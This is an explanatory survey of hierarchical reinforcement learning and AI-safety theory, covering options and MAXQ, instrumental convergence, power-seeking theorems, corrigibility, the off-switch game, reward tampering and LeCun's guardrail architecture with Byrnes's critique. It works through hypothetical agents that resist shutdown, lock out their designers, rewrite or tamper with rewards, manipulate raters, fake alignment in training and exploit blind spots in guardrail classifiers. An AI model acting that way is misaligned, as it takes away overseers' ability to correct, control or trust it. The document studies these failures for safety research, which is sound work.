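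An option for docking with a battery charger might start only when the charger is in sight, and end when the robot has docked or lost sight of it. An option's policy responds to each new state, unlike a fixed macro-action, which runs the same sequence of actions whatever happens. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step.

Let V_O(s) be the highest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent can get from state s when it chooses only among the options in a set O. Then

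V_O(s) = max over o of E[ R + γ^k V_O(s′) ],

where the maximum covers the options that may start in s. The option o lasts k steps, earns a discounted reward R along the way and ends in state s′. E is the average over the possible outcomes, since k, R and s′ may depend on chance. This is Bellman's equation with options in place of single actions, so the factor γ^k discounts the value of s′ for k steps of delay instead of one.

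V_O, the best value achievable using only the options in a set O, can be lower than V*, the best value achievable with single actions. But an agent that plans with these options achieves V_O if its model of each option is correct. Sutton and colleagues contrast this with planning that leaves out parts of the state, as ABSTRIPS does, where an agent may achieve less than its planned value even if its models are correct.

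They demonstrated the saving in a simulated building of four rooms joined by hallways. Each of eight options led from anywhere in one room to one of that room's two exits. The planner repeatedly updated the value of every state. With the goal in a hallway, it had a complete optimal policy after two rounds of updates, while a planner with single-step actions had spread correct values only two cells from the goal. With the goal in the middle of a room, the planner also needed single-step actions, because every option ended in a hallway.

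Extra options can also make planning slower. Suppose a designer adds 10 options to 10 basic actions. If a plan of two options is enough, the search covers only 20^2 = 400 sequences. But if no option helps and the plan takes six basic actions, the search covers 20^6 = 64,000,000 sequences, compared with 10^6 = 1,000,000 without the options. Sutton and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same problem in planners with too many macro-actions.

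### The near door and the far door

Suppose a robot stands in a room with two doors and has to reach a goal outside. Each step costs 1.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The upper level sets the subgoal "leave the room". Any door satisfies this subgoal, so the lower level, which minimises its own steps, takes the nearest one. The upper level then takes the shortest path from there, and the whole trip takes 12 steps, although a 7-step route exists.

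Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, uses a similar maze to distinguish two standards of optimality. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a problem into subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. A set of policies is *hierarchically optimal* if no other set that fits the same hierarchy earns more total reward. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. The hierarchy permits both the 12-step trip, which is recursively optimal, and the 7-step trip, which is hierarchically optimal. Dietterich proves that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy.

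Each level is therefore optimal for its own subgoal, but the agent as a whole fails its top objective. If the robot has to arrive within ten steps, it always fails a task that its hierarchy could do. An engineer who tests the levels separately will find no fault in either, and further training won't help because each has already learned the best policy for the objective it was given. The subgoal also doesn't limit the loss. The lower level would still choose the near door if the route from there to the goal took 1,000 steps or was dangerous, because its objective includes neither the length nor the danger of that route.

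A poorly defined subtask can prevent the agent from ever finishing. In Dietterich's maze, the robot must leave a left-hand room and reach a goal in the right-hand one. Suppose the subtask for the right-hand room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, which mirrors the definition for the left-hand room. From most positions, the quickest way to end this subtask is to go back through a door. Back in the left-hand room, the robot starts that room's subtask and leaves again, so it goes back and forth forever, completing one subtask after another. The programmer can fix this by counting only arrival at the goal as success. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make and warns that they can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

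### Passing value information down

The lower level makes the right choice if its objective includes each door's value to the upper level. If the near door has a value of −10 and the far door −3, the lower level compares −2 − 10 = −12 with −4 − 3 = −7 and takes the far door. These are terminal values, placed at the end of a subtask instead of at the planning horizon. They don't have to be exact, because the lower level takes the far door whenever that door's value exceeds the near door's by more than 2. The true difference is 7, so the estimated difference can be almost 5 too small.

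The programmer can guess the value of each door, or a program can start from a guess, solve all the subtasks, recompute the values from the result and repeat. Dietterich reports that Dean and Lin proved in 1995 that this procedure converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly is not always faster than solving the original problem without levels.

Door values also make a subtask harder to reuse. A policy for leaving the room by the nearest door depends only on where the robot is, so it works for any goal. If the door values depend on the goal, the policy must too. For a room with 50 cells and 20 possible goals, the agent has to learn up to 1,000 choices instead of 50. Much of MAXQ's speed comes from ignoring such information. In one of Dietterich's navigation tests, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as ordinary reinforcement learning when its subtasks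 could ignore irrelevant parts of the state, and much more slowly when they could not. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the designer passes extra features, such as the destination, only to the subtasks that need them.

Some penalties are hard to assign to a single subtask. Dietterich considers a taxi that loses 1 point for each move and 20 points if it runs out of fuel. The top level decides when to refuel, so intuitively the subtask of driving to an address should not depend on the fuel level. But without that information, the stored values for the driving subtask can't predict the 20-point penalty. Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to split the reward by hand, so that the move penalties count toward the driving subtask and the fuel penalty counts toward the top level. He found this easy in every problem he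 studied and left automating it to future research. After the split, the driving subtask's reward gives no incentive to stop when fuel is low, so the top level has to account for the fuel needed for the whole drive before starting it.

The designer could instead define a separate subtask for each door. The upper level then compares 12 steps with 7 and picks the far door. Dietterich points out that the conflict between the two standards doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one state. However, a subtask that ends at a single door can still end in different states, because the robot may arrive with a full battery or a nearly empty one.

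Requiring an option to end in one exact state can also waste time. Sutton and colleagues simulated a weight that had to move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought it to rest at position 1, and the other could take it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at 2. An agent that finished the first option before starting the second needed more than 200 steps because it had to stop halfway.

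### Ending options early

The same agent needed only 121 steps when it could abandon the first option partway, which Sutton and colleagues call interruption. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again has the higher value.

If an agent interrupts an option whenever switching has a higher expected total reward than continuing, its expected total reward is provably never lower than if it completed every option, and is higher from any state where it has some chance of making such a switch. Suppose the agent interrupts one option and afterwards completes every option as before. It gains at the switch and loses nothing elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to each later interruption.

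In another simulation, an agent crossed an open area using seven options, each of which led straight to a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cut the corners and took 474 steps, while the best possible route took 425. The extra 49 steps are the trade-off for planning with seven options instead of an unlimited number of small movements.

An agent that may interrupt its options needs to know more than one that always finishes them, because it needs correct values for comparing options in every state along the way, not only in states where one may end. Dietterich found that if an agent trains by completing its subtasks and then suddenly starts interrupting them, the results are "quite bad", because it has never properly learned the values in many of those states. Training with constant interruption also fails, because the upper levels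 need to learn from where completed subtasks lead.

He therefore limited the number of steps before control returned to the top level. This limit has the same role as K in the receding-horizon loop. In a simulated taxi task, it started at 500 steps and fell by 10 after each trial until it reached 1. The passenger sometimes changed destination just after the taxi set off, so a taxi that completed every drive would first go to the old address.

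Interruption does not help the robot in the room with two doors if "leave the room" is the only option available there. Whenever the robot stops on its way to the near door, it has to choose the same option again, and that option's policy still leads to the near door.

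## Theory of instrumental goals and of agents that accept correction

A designer who divides a planner into levels chooses many of its subgoals by hand, but a search can also find subgoals that nobody chose, such as the coffee robot's trip to its charger. A robot that delivers mail or mops floors also has to charge, although its final goal is different.

### The same means to different ends

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that this pattern extends well beyond batteries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in 2012 and called it *instrumental convergence*. He argued that some things raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and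 more resources. Even a machine that only calculates digits of pi could use more computers, and it might treat people as a threat because they could switch it off. Bostrom thought these points outlined an argument that building a machine far more intelligent than people would by default end in catastrophe.

The argument for instrumental convergence infers what an agent will do from what would help it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, yet he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have several goals. He could use the money from a bank robbery but wouldn't commit one even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A planner could similarly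 have a penalty for harm in its objective, which Yann LeCun's proposed guardrails would supply. An agent may also pursue power only to a modest degree. For the argument to end in catastrophe, Thorstad says, many agents would have to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds fault with two existing accounts.

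### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. It assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite Markov decision process, a model in which the agent always knows which of finitely many states it is in, each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities, and each state has a reward.

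The proofs use a counting argument, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates with Pac-Man, who either runs into a ghost or escapes and ends up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Running into the ghost gets the 10 in two of them. In the other four, Pac-Man has to survive to reach the best outcome, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

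Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ].

V*(s) is again the highest discounted total reward achievable from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s already. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front converts the total into a weighted average of future rewards. A state therefore has high power if an agent there could do well under many objectives.

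In the main example, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a left-hand room or enter a right-hand room. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent receives one state's reward forever, so its power is 1/2. Each room has two inner states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in whichever has the higher reward, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one state and visit the other at most every second step.

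| Discount factor γ | Shutdown | Left-hand room | Right-hand room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.652 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.667 |

The rooms differ little for a short-sighted agent. With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and going left is as likely to be optimal as going right.

The general theorems apply to any probability distribution over reward functions, not only uniform ones. Each distribution has variants, which come from changing which state gets which reward. Suppose that, after some states swap labels, the agent can do everything from state A that it can do from state B. Then A gives the agent more power than B under at least as many variants as it gives less. Similarly, if two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach any other way, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the other,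 moving to the larger region is optimal under at least as many variants as moving to the smaller one. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that leads only to itself. No region is smaller, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most variants.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but their theorems do not prove this.

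Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and required only that the decision-making procedure be *retargetable*. Suppose each parameter setting that leads Pac-Man to the ghost can be matched with n settings that lead him to fruit, with no fruit setting matched twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to fruit as to the ghost. An agent that picks an outcome at random also meets their condition, since it picks fruit two times in three when two of the three outcomes are fruit. The result therefore covers many more systems but depends less on planning. An agent with no goal shows the same tendency if enough of the possible outcomes require survival.

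### Objections to counting goals

Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He lets the desires cover the agent's own conduct as well as the results, since an agent that calculates pi might dislike stopping to gather resources. He assumes that every outcome has the same expected value, that an outcome's value is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and that the values of different outcomes are independent. In a single decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options, including survival and death.

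Some biases appear when there are more options or several decisions in a row. If desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected value is seldom extreme because it averages over several outcomes, so an act with one certain outcome is more often the best or the worst option. The agent also favours acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others, and all five values come from the same distribution. Today's prize has an even chance of beating any particular later one, but it is the best of the five only one time in five, so the agent waits four times in five.

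The agent's third bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between a and b, and changing its desires now would make it choose a. It compares "change and get a" with the better of "keep and get a" and "keep and get b". If the three values are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require goal preservation. Even if that is right, a planner that scores every plan by its present objective will usually give a low score to abandoning that objective.

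Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. An option can offer more later choices and still make survival less likely, as he shows with an agent that can either stop safely or play Russian roulette. If it survives a round, it faces the same choice again, so roulette offers more possible later choices. All else equal, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to stop. The power-seeking theorems also imply a bias towards larger sets of possible futures, so the results agree more than the titles suggest. The dispute is mainly over whether keeping options open in real decisions requires survival, resources or control over people. Gallow thinks that eliminating humanity might even reduce the number of choices an agent faces, because other agents force it to make more decisions.

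Thorstad raises a problem about what counts as an option. Suppose the designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, and the designer has an easy way to make agents safe. If an intelligent agent would treat all these states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument that it will avoid a single shutdown state is also weaker.

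Thorstad also doubts that counting possible reward functions helps much in predicting what kind of agent training will produce. There are far more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but a decently raised person is still unlikely to harm her. Whether AI training selects goals as reliably as a decent upbringing does is an empirical question, and the theorems do not model training. To support his view, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do halfway through a long task.

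### A resource that pays off later

The planning horizon affects which instrumental goals a search will find. Suppose a resource costs 1 now and returns 0.5 at each later step. A planner without a terminal value, and without discounting, scores the purchase as

−1 + 0.5 · (H − 1).

| H | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 |

Leaving the resource alone scores 0, so the planner strictly prefers acquiring it only if H is at least 4. The resource could be money, a faster computer or a second copy of the agent.

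A terminal value can lead an agent to buy the resource without a longer search. Suppose the task lasts ten steps and the agent has learned from earlier runs that owning the resource after the first step is worth 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. With H = 1, it scores the purchase as −1 + 4.5 = 3.5 and buys. A planner that searches all ten steps gives the purchase the same score. If the task is endless and the discount factor is γ, a one-step planner with an exact terminal value buys whenever γ is above 2/3.

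An engineer who inspects only the search would mistake this agent for a short-sighted one. To make it short-sighted, the engineer also has to limit how far ahead the terminal value reaches, or train the agent so that later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions, as the MONA method does.

### Do trained systems plan over consequences?

This theory applies only to systems that choose their actions by their consequences. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that AI models will have goals in a modest sense. If a rat has learned to walk three steps and press a lever, and it walks six steps when the lever is farther away, describing it as trying to reach the lever helps predict its behaviour. A language model that helps its user despite obstacles has a goal in the same sense. The common stories of AI takeover also assume that training gives a model preferences about the state of the world that hold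 in every context and reach beyond the current training episode, and that the model plans to satisfy them. The essay finds the arguments for these assumptions unconvincing.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) distinguishes being able to plan from acting on a plan. A language model may be able to produce an excellent plan for taking over a company's computers, while the process that determines its actions never uses such plans.

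One argument that training will nevertheless produce long-term goals is based on simplicity. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that cover many cases. Evan Hubinger and others argue that "bring about X" is simpler than "bring about X, but only until the end of this episode", so training should tend to produce the goal without the time limit. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* calls Hubinger's defence of this claim fairly cursory. The argument applies only if the network represents its goal as a desired outcome with a time limit added, which a network that learned only how to respond to each request would not do.

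### Long-term goals from short training

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave a different prediction in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026. He was speaking for himself, not for Google. He said developers won't run reinforcement learning over year-long episodes but perhaps over "a week or a month at most". A model trained this way should by default learn to use any chance to score highly within that time, including by cheating. Taking over the world would serve a much longer-term goal. Shah finds it plausible that deception learned on short tasks could carry over to long ones, but he does not expect it by default.

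Wiblin gives the limit as "a week at most" in his summary of the episode and presents it as current practice. But Shah's original remark was a guess about the future and allowed for a month. Shah made it before Anthropic released the third version of its safety policy in February 2026, and so before that summer's incidents with long-running agents.

The resource example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose each training episode lasts two steps. Buying the resource scores −0.5 and leaving it scores 0, so training discourages buying. This supports Shah's prediction, because investments that pay off after the episode ends only lower the score. An agent that cares only about the current episode therefore leaves the resource alone. But an agent that already cares about the distant future and knows it is in training may do the same, because buying would cause training to change its goals. Both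 agents score 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. Hubinger calls the second case *deceptive alignment*. It requires a long-term goal to arise before training rewards one, which Shah does not expect by default.

An agent can also come to treat a means as an end without any long-term planning. Thorstad cites an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. An agent that learned in short episodes to gather money or computer access might keep gathering them in a much longer run. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems, and that broader training should make such mistakes rarer. The length of an agent's training episodes therefore doesn't determine how it behaves in a longer run, which depends on how its training generalises.

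### Attempts that could not succeed

An agent may try to gain power even when it has no chance of keeping it. Thorstad's 2026 formulation of the catastrophic claim allows for this, since it concerns what agents pursue and what would follow "if successful". A planner acts on its estimate of success, which may be wrong. Suppose it values control of a computer network at 100, a failed attempt at −5 and doing nothing at 0. It makes the attempt if it estimates the chance of success at more than 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. If the true chance is zero but its world model gives 10 per cent, the agent calculates an expected value of 5.5 and makes the attempt.

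Shah raises the possibility that an agent might behave well until it has enough power to succeed. To do this, the agent must judge its prospects accurately and care about results far enough ahead to make waiting worthwhile. An agent with a short horizon or a poor world model might instead make an early attempt that people can detect. Shah suspects that in some current examples of scheming, models are playing the part of an incompetent evil AI from science fiction. Such a model might not estimate its chances at all. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a stable long-term goal, although the attempt may still do damage.

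### Agents that accept correction

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build an agent that accepts correction even if its designers gave it the wrong objective. A *corrigible* agent lets its designers change it or shut it down, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them to prevent this. It also maintains the shutdown mechanism, or at least reports faults in it, and ensures that any systems it builds are corrigible too.

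Adding a reward for shutdown does not achieve this. Suppose the agent expects a value of 10 from continuing its task and 0 if someone presses the off button. If blocking the button reduces the value it expects from the task by only 1, the agent will block it when a press seems likely. If the designers assign a value of 20 to shutdown, the agent has a reason to press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it. They could instead assign exactly 10, so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a press.

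Soares and colleagues analysed this last approach, called *utility indifference*, and found that it gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. If checking the button would lower its score from 10 to 9.9, the agent skips the check. They concluded that no known proposal met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to make deference useful to the agent. Their agent doesn't know exactly what the human wants, and it treats the human's use of the off switch as information about those preferences.

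Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The agent has three options:

- act at once, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and let the human decide, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if the human knows the action's true value

The agent defers because the human will stop the action exactly when it is harmful. Disabling the off switch would reduce the expected value from 6 to 2.

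Now suppose the human blocks a good action with probability e and permits a bad one with the same probability. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e.

| Human error rate e | Value of deferring | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | defer |
| 0.2 | 4 | defer |
| 0.4 | 2 | defer or act |
| 0.5 | 1 | act |

The agent's confidence matters as well. Let p be its probability that the action is good, with p at least 1/2. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better only when

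e < 1 − p.

The agent defers if the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. If the agent's probability of being right is p = 0.95, it overrules anyone who errs more than 5 per cent of the time. At p = 1, it gains nothing by deferring even to a human who never errs, so it acts alone if asking has any disadvantage.

This would be reasonable if p were always accurate, but p is the agent's own estimate, and an agent with a faulty model of human wishes can be confident and wrong. It will then ignore the off switch in the very case the designers installed it for. An agent that keeps learning what people want may also defer less as it becomes more certain. In the game, the agent's reason to defer therefore depends on well-founded uncertainty, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts correction even when its designers have made a mistake.

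### Incentives to change the reward function

An agent may also be able to change the objective it uses to score its plans. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses when an agent has an incentive to do so.

Suppose the coffee robot plans five steps ahead and receives a reward of 1 for each delivery, which takes one step. It can also spend a step rewriting its reward function so that every later step gives a reward of 100. If it scores each future step by the reward function in place at that step, five deliveries total 5 and rewriting totals 400, so it rewrites the function and stops delivering coffee.

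The designers can remove this incentive by having the robot score every future step with its current reward function. Five deliveries are still worth 5, but rewriting is now worth 0 because the current function rewards only deliveries and the rewritten robot would make none.

However, this change can give the robot a reason to resist correction. Suppose the designers plan to switch it from coffee to tea after the first step. If the robot predicts that it will then deliver tea, its current function gives allowing the switch a value of 1. If it instead spends the first step locking the designers out, it can then make four coffee deliveries, for a value of 4. It therefore locks them out, for much the same reason that Gallow's agent tends to keep its desires.

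Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that ignores the possibility that its objective will change. This robot plans five coffee deliveries, worth 5, and sees no benefit in spending a step on the lock. After it makes one delivery, the designers change its objective and it switches to tea. Its plans are therefore inconsistent over time. This inconsistency is a fault in the agent that waits forever, but it is useful here because it removes the incentive to protect the old objective. It does not give the robot a reason to help the designers make the change.

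Other incentives remain even if the reward function never changes. If the function counts signals from a sensor on the tray, the robot can press the sensor instead of delivering coffee and still get the maximum score under its current objective. If the robot learns its reward function from people's ratings, it may gain by influencing the people who give them. An agent that treats ratings as evidence of what people want has less reason to do this, because a rating it has manipulated is poor evidence. But the agent needs a correct model of how people arrive at their ratings, including how its own behaviour affects those ratings.

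## The dispute over building the objective and its guardrails into the planner

An agent's objective is unprotected if the agent can rewrite its reward function or lock out its designers. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants to permanently fix the most basic part of the objective and include penalties for harm in it, so that harmful plans score badly during the search. He left Meta in late 2025, and his company AMI Labs is building world models that choose actions by their predicted results, as Observer reported in *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). His critics doubt that anyone knows how to write the penalties for harm.

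### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals. The cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort, and the actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. These five modules and a world model carry out the receding-horizon loop. Unlike a classical controller, the agent learns its world model and part of its cost.

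The cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + … + u_k·IC_k(s) + v₁·TC₁(s) + … + v_l·TC_l(s).

The IC terms make up the *intrinsic cost*, which the designers write and training can't change. LeCun's examples include low battery, dangerous heat and pain in nearby people. The TC terms make up the *trainable critic*, which predicts future intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the agent retrieves from memory a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, then adjusts the critic to reduce its prediction error. The critic therefore supplies a terminal value and can also express subgoals.

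The configurator sets the weights u and v so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, but adjustable weights weaken this protection, because a fixed term with a weight of zero has no effect on the plan. Designers could fix the weights of the safety terms as well. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator among the open questions.

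In two lectures titled *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2023, 2024) separated a task cost from guardrail costs. The task cost measures how far the end of the plan is from the goal. The guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way, so a harmful step is penalized even if the plan reaches the goal.

The same scheme works on several levels. In LeCun's example, an agent plans a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris and sets a subgoal of reaching the airport. The level below minimises the distance to the airport, which involves going down to the street and taking a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails. In the example of the robot in a room with two doors, a lower-level guardrail could stop the robot from taking a dangerous step inside the room. A danger beyond either door lies outside the lower level's horizon, so the upper level's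 coarser model would have to include it.

A guardrail can only use information that the world model keeps. LeCun's models predict an abstract description of the future instead of every pixel, and Meta AI explains that the encoder may drop information that is hard to predict. A guardrail against collisions needs information about where a person will step next, but the encoder may drop it because it is hard to predict.

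The agent can also act without planning. LeCun proposes training a fast, reactive policy to copy the planner's actions. When this policy is in control, the agent doesn't compare predicted costs before it acts, so the guardrails affect its behaviour only through the actions the policy learned to copy.

### The safety claim

LeCun argues that such an agent is safe because of how it selects its actions. It carries out the lowest-cost plan its search can find, and people write the costs, so it can only pursue the goals it was given within its guardrails. In 2023 LeCun concluded that guardrails can make these systems safe, and in 2024 he added "by construction". He regards the fear that robots will take over as a projection of human nature onto machines, arguing that even in people intelligence doesn't go with a desire to dominate.

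He contrasts this with language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37 per cent. The formula assumes that no later token can repair an error, but current models often correct themselves. A world model's errors can also build up from one predicted step to the next.

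LeCun's claim is sound as an account of the planner's search. The agent's safety also depends on whether the costs measure what people care about and whether the world model predicts correctly. His slides list learning the cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

### Drives and the goals they create

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, answered the 2022 paper in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He starts with three of the drives LeCun suggests for the intrinsic cost, each of which leads to instrumental convergence. If a low battery raises this cost and people might not recharge the agent, plans that secure its access to a charger score well. A cost for pain favours plans that stop people from damaging the agent. A curiosity drive favours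 plans that let it explore without asking permission.

Suppose the coffee robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step with an empty battery. It predicts a 30 per cent chance that the staff will forget to charge it before a weekend of 100 steps, an expected cost of 30. It can avoid this by blocking a charging bay for its own use, at a cost of 5. A guardrail prevents the robot from doing so only if the penalty for blocking the bay is above 25. The designers must have thought of this case or written a guardrail general enough to cover it. A short horizon removes the incentive to secure the bay, or any other resource that is useful only later, unless the critic restores it.

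Designers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks the agent may not work at all without curiosity. LeCun still lists curiosity objectives among the open problems, as a way for the agent to explore and correct its world model. Byrnes adds that many useful tasks, such as designing a better solar cell, create similar incentives. He shows that these incentives can arise, but their strength depends on the weights, the horizon and the other costs, none of which LeCun's paper specifies.

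### A cost for concern about people

One objection is that people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, yet many are kind. Byrnes replies that people have separate motives for kindness, and that nobody knows what code would produce such motives in this kind of agent. LeCun suggests that the agent could find it rewarding when nearby people feel joy and unpleasant when they feel pain, but he gives no method for building this.

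Byrnes sketches a design for the intrinsic cost, which he says is only his guess at what LeCun has in mind. Workers watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby people are joyful, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they thank it deliriously. This might earn top ratings for company, joy and praise, and the lowest for pain. He thinks some failure of this type is fairly likely, though he doesn't claim that the agent would do exactly this.

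A commenter objected that in LeCun's design the cost module reads the world model's internal description, not raw video. Byrnes answered that this makes the ratings harder to obtain, because people would have to judge descriptions they can't easily read. The description also changes as the world model learns, while the cost module stays frozen. For example, a number that once encoded the distance to the nearest person might later encode something else, and the guardrail would then penalise the wrong thing. Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning, perhaps until it changed little over five years, so that people and safety modules could keep up, but this would leave the agent with an outdated model.

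### How a search finds a guardrail's mistakes

Freezing a learned cost doesn't correct its errors. Byrnes argues that the planner's search will favor plans that exploit them, because a harmful plan that the cost module wrongly rates as harmless can have the lowest total cost. His example is an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own films and finds a strange texture that scores far higher than any real happy person. The critic has the same weakness when the agent considers plans unlike anything in its experience.

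Suppose the coffee robot has stopped at the crates, and someone is still stacking them. Each move adds 1 to a plan's penalty. The guardrail is a classifier that adds 100 if it detects that the plan would hurt someone. The designers trained the classifier on pictures of people standing up.

| Plan | Moves | Hurts someone | Classifier output | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through the crates now | 4 | yes | harmful | 104 |
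| Wait until the person crouches behind the crates, then push | 6 | yes | harmless | 6 |
| Take the south corridor | 18 | no | harmless | 18 |

The robot waits and then pushes. Suppose the search covers 10,000 plans and the classifier misjudges only this one. The classifier is then 99.99 per cent accurate, and a random draw would select this plan only once in 10,000 times on average, but the planner selects it every time because the error gives it the best score. Raising the penalty to a million changes nothing, because the classifier doesn't flag this plan.

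A more thorough search is more likely to find a harmful shortcut that the classifier misses. If the classifier misses each harmful shortcut independently with probability 1 in 10,000, a search over 100 of them has a 1 per cent chance of finding one it misses. With 10,000 shortcuts, the chance is 63 per cent, and with 100,000 it is above 99.9 per cent. A real classifier's mistakes are correlated, so the exact figures would differ.

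The designers could also penalise unfamiliar plans. A penalty of 15 raises the crouching plan's total to 21, so the robot takes the south corridor. But if the robot has never used that corridor, the same penalty raises the detour's total to 33, and the robot chooses the harmful plan again. Byrnes sees some promise in the approach but expects the obvious versions to stop an agent from learning or inventing anything new.

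### Proposed repairs

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) replies to Byrnes by proposing changes to H-JEPA, LeCun's layered world model. One addition is an "Altruism Controller", which records how much of a plan's cost normally comes from terms about people and how much from terms such as power and resources. In a new context, or if the power and resource terms have an unusually large influence, the controller triggers planning at a higher level or reconfigures the actor. The post concedes that the controller could fail or that the agent could tamper with it. The controller would also miss the crouching person, because the guardrail adds no cost to either the harmful plan or the detour, so both look like ordinary trips with no cost to people.

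The post also proposes extra critics that check plans against human standards in ethics, psychology, science and other fields. Two critics that each miss 1 harmful plan in 10,000 would together miss only 1 in 100 million if their errors were independent. But if both learned from pictures of people standing up, they would probably make the same mistake. The post acknowledges that people disagree about these standards and that a network may be unable to learn them from examples. A commenter replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if the standard were one person's opinions.

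LeCun expects engineers to solve alignment gradually, "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems" (isolated test environments). He compares designing objectives to making laws, which already guide people and organisations. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* compares AI safety to turbojet safety, which nobody could usefully have worked on in 1920, and argues that cars and aeroplanes became safe through repeated refinement. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the level of risk to that of air travel.

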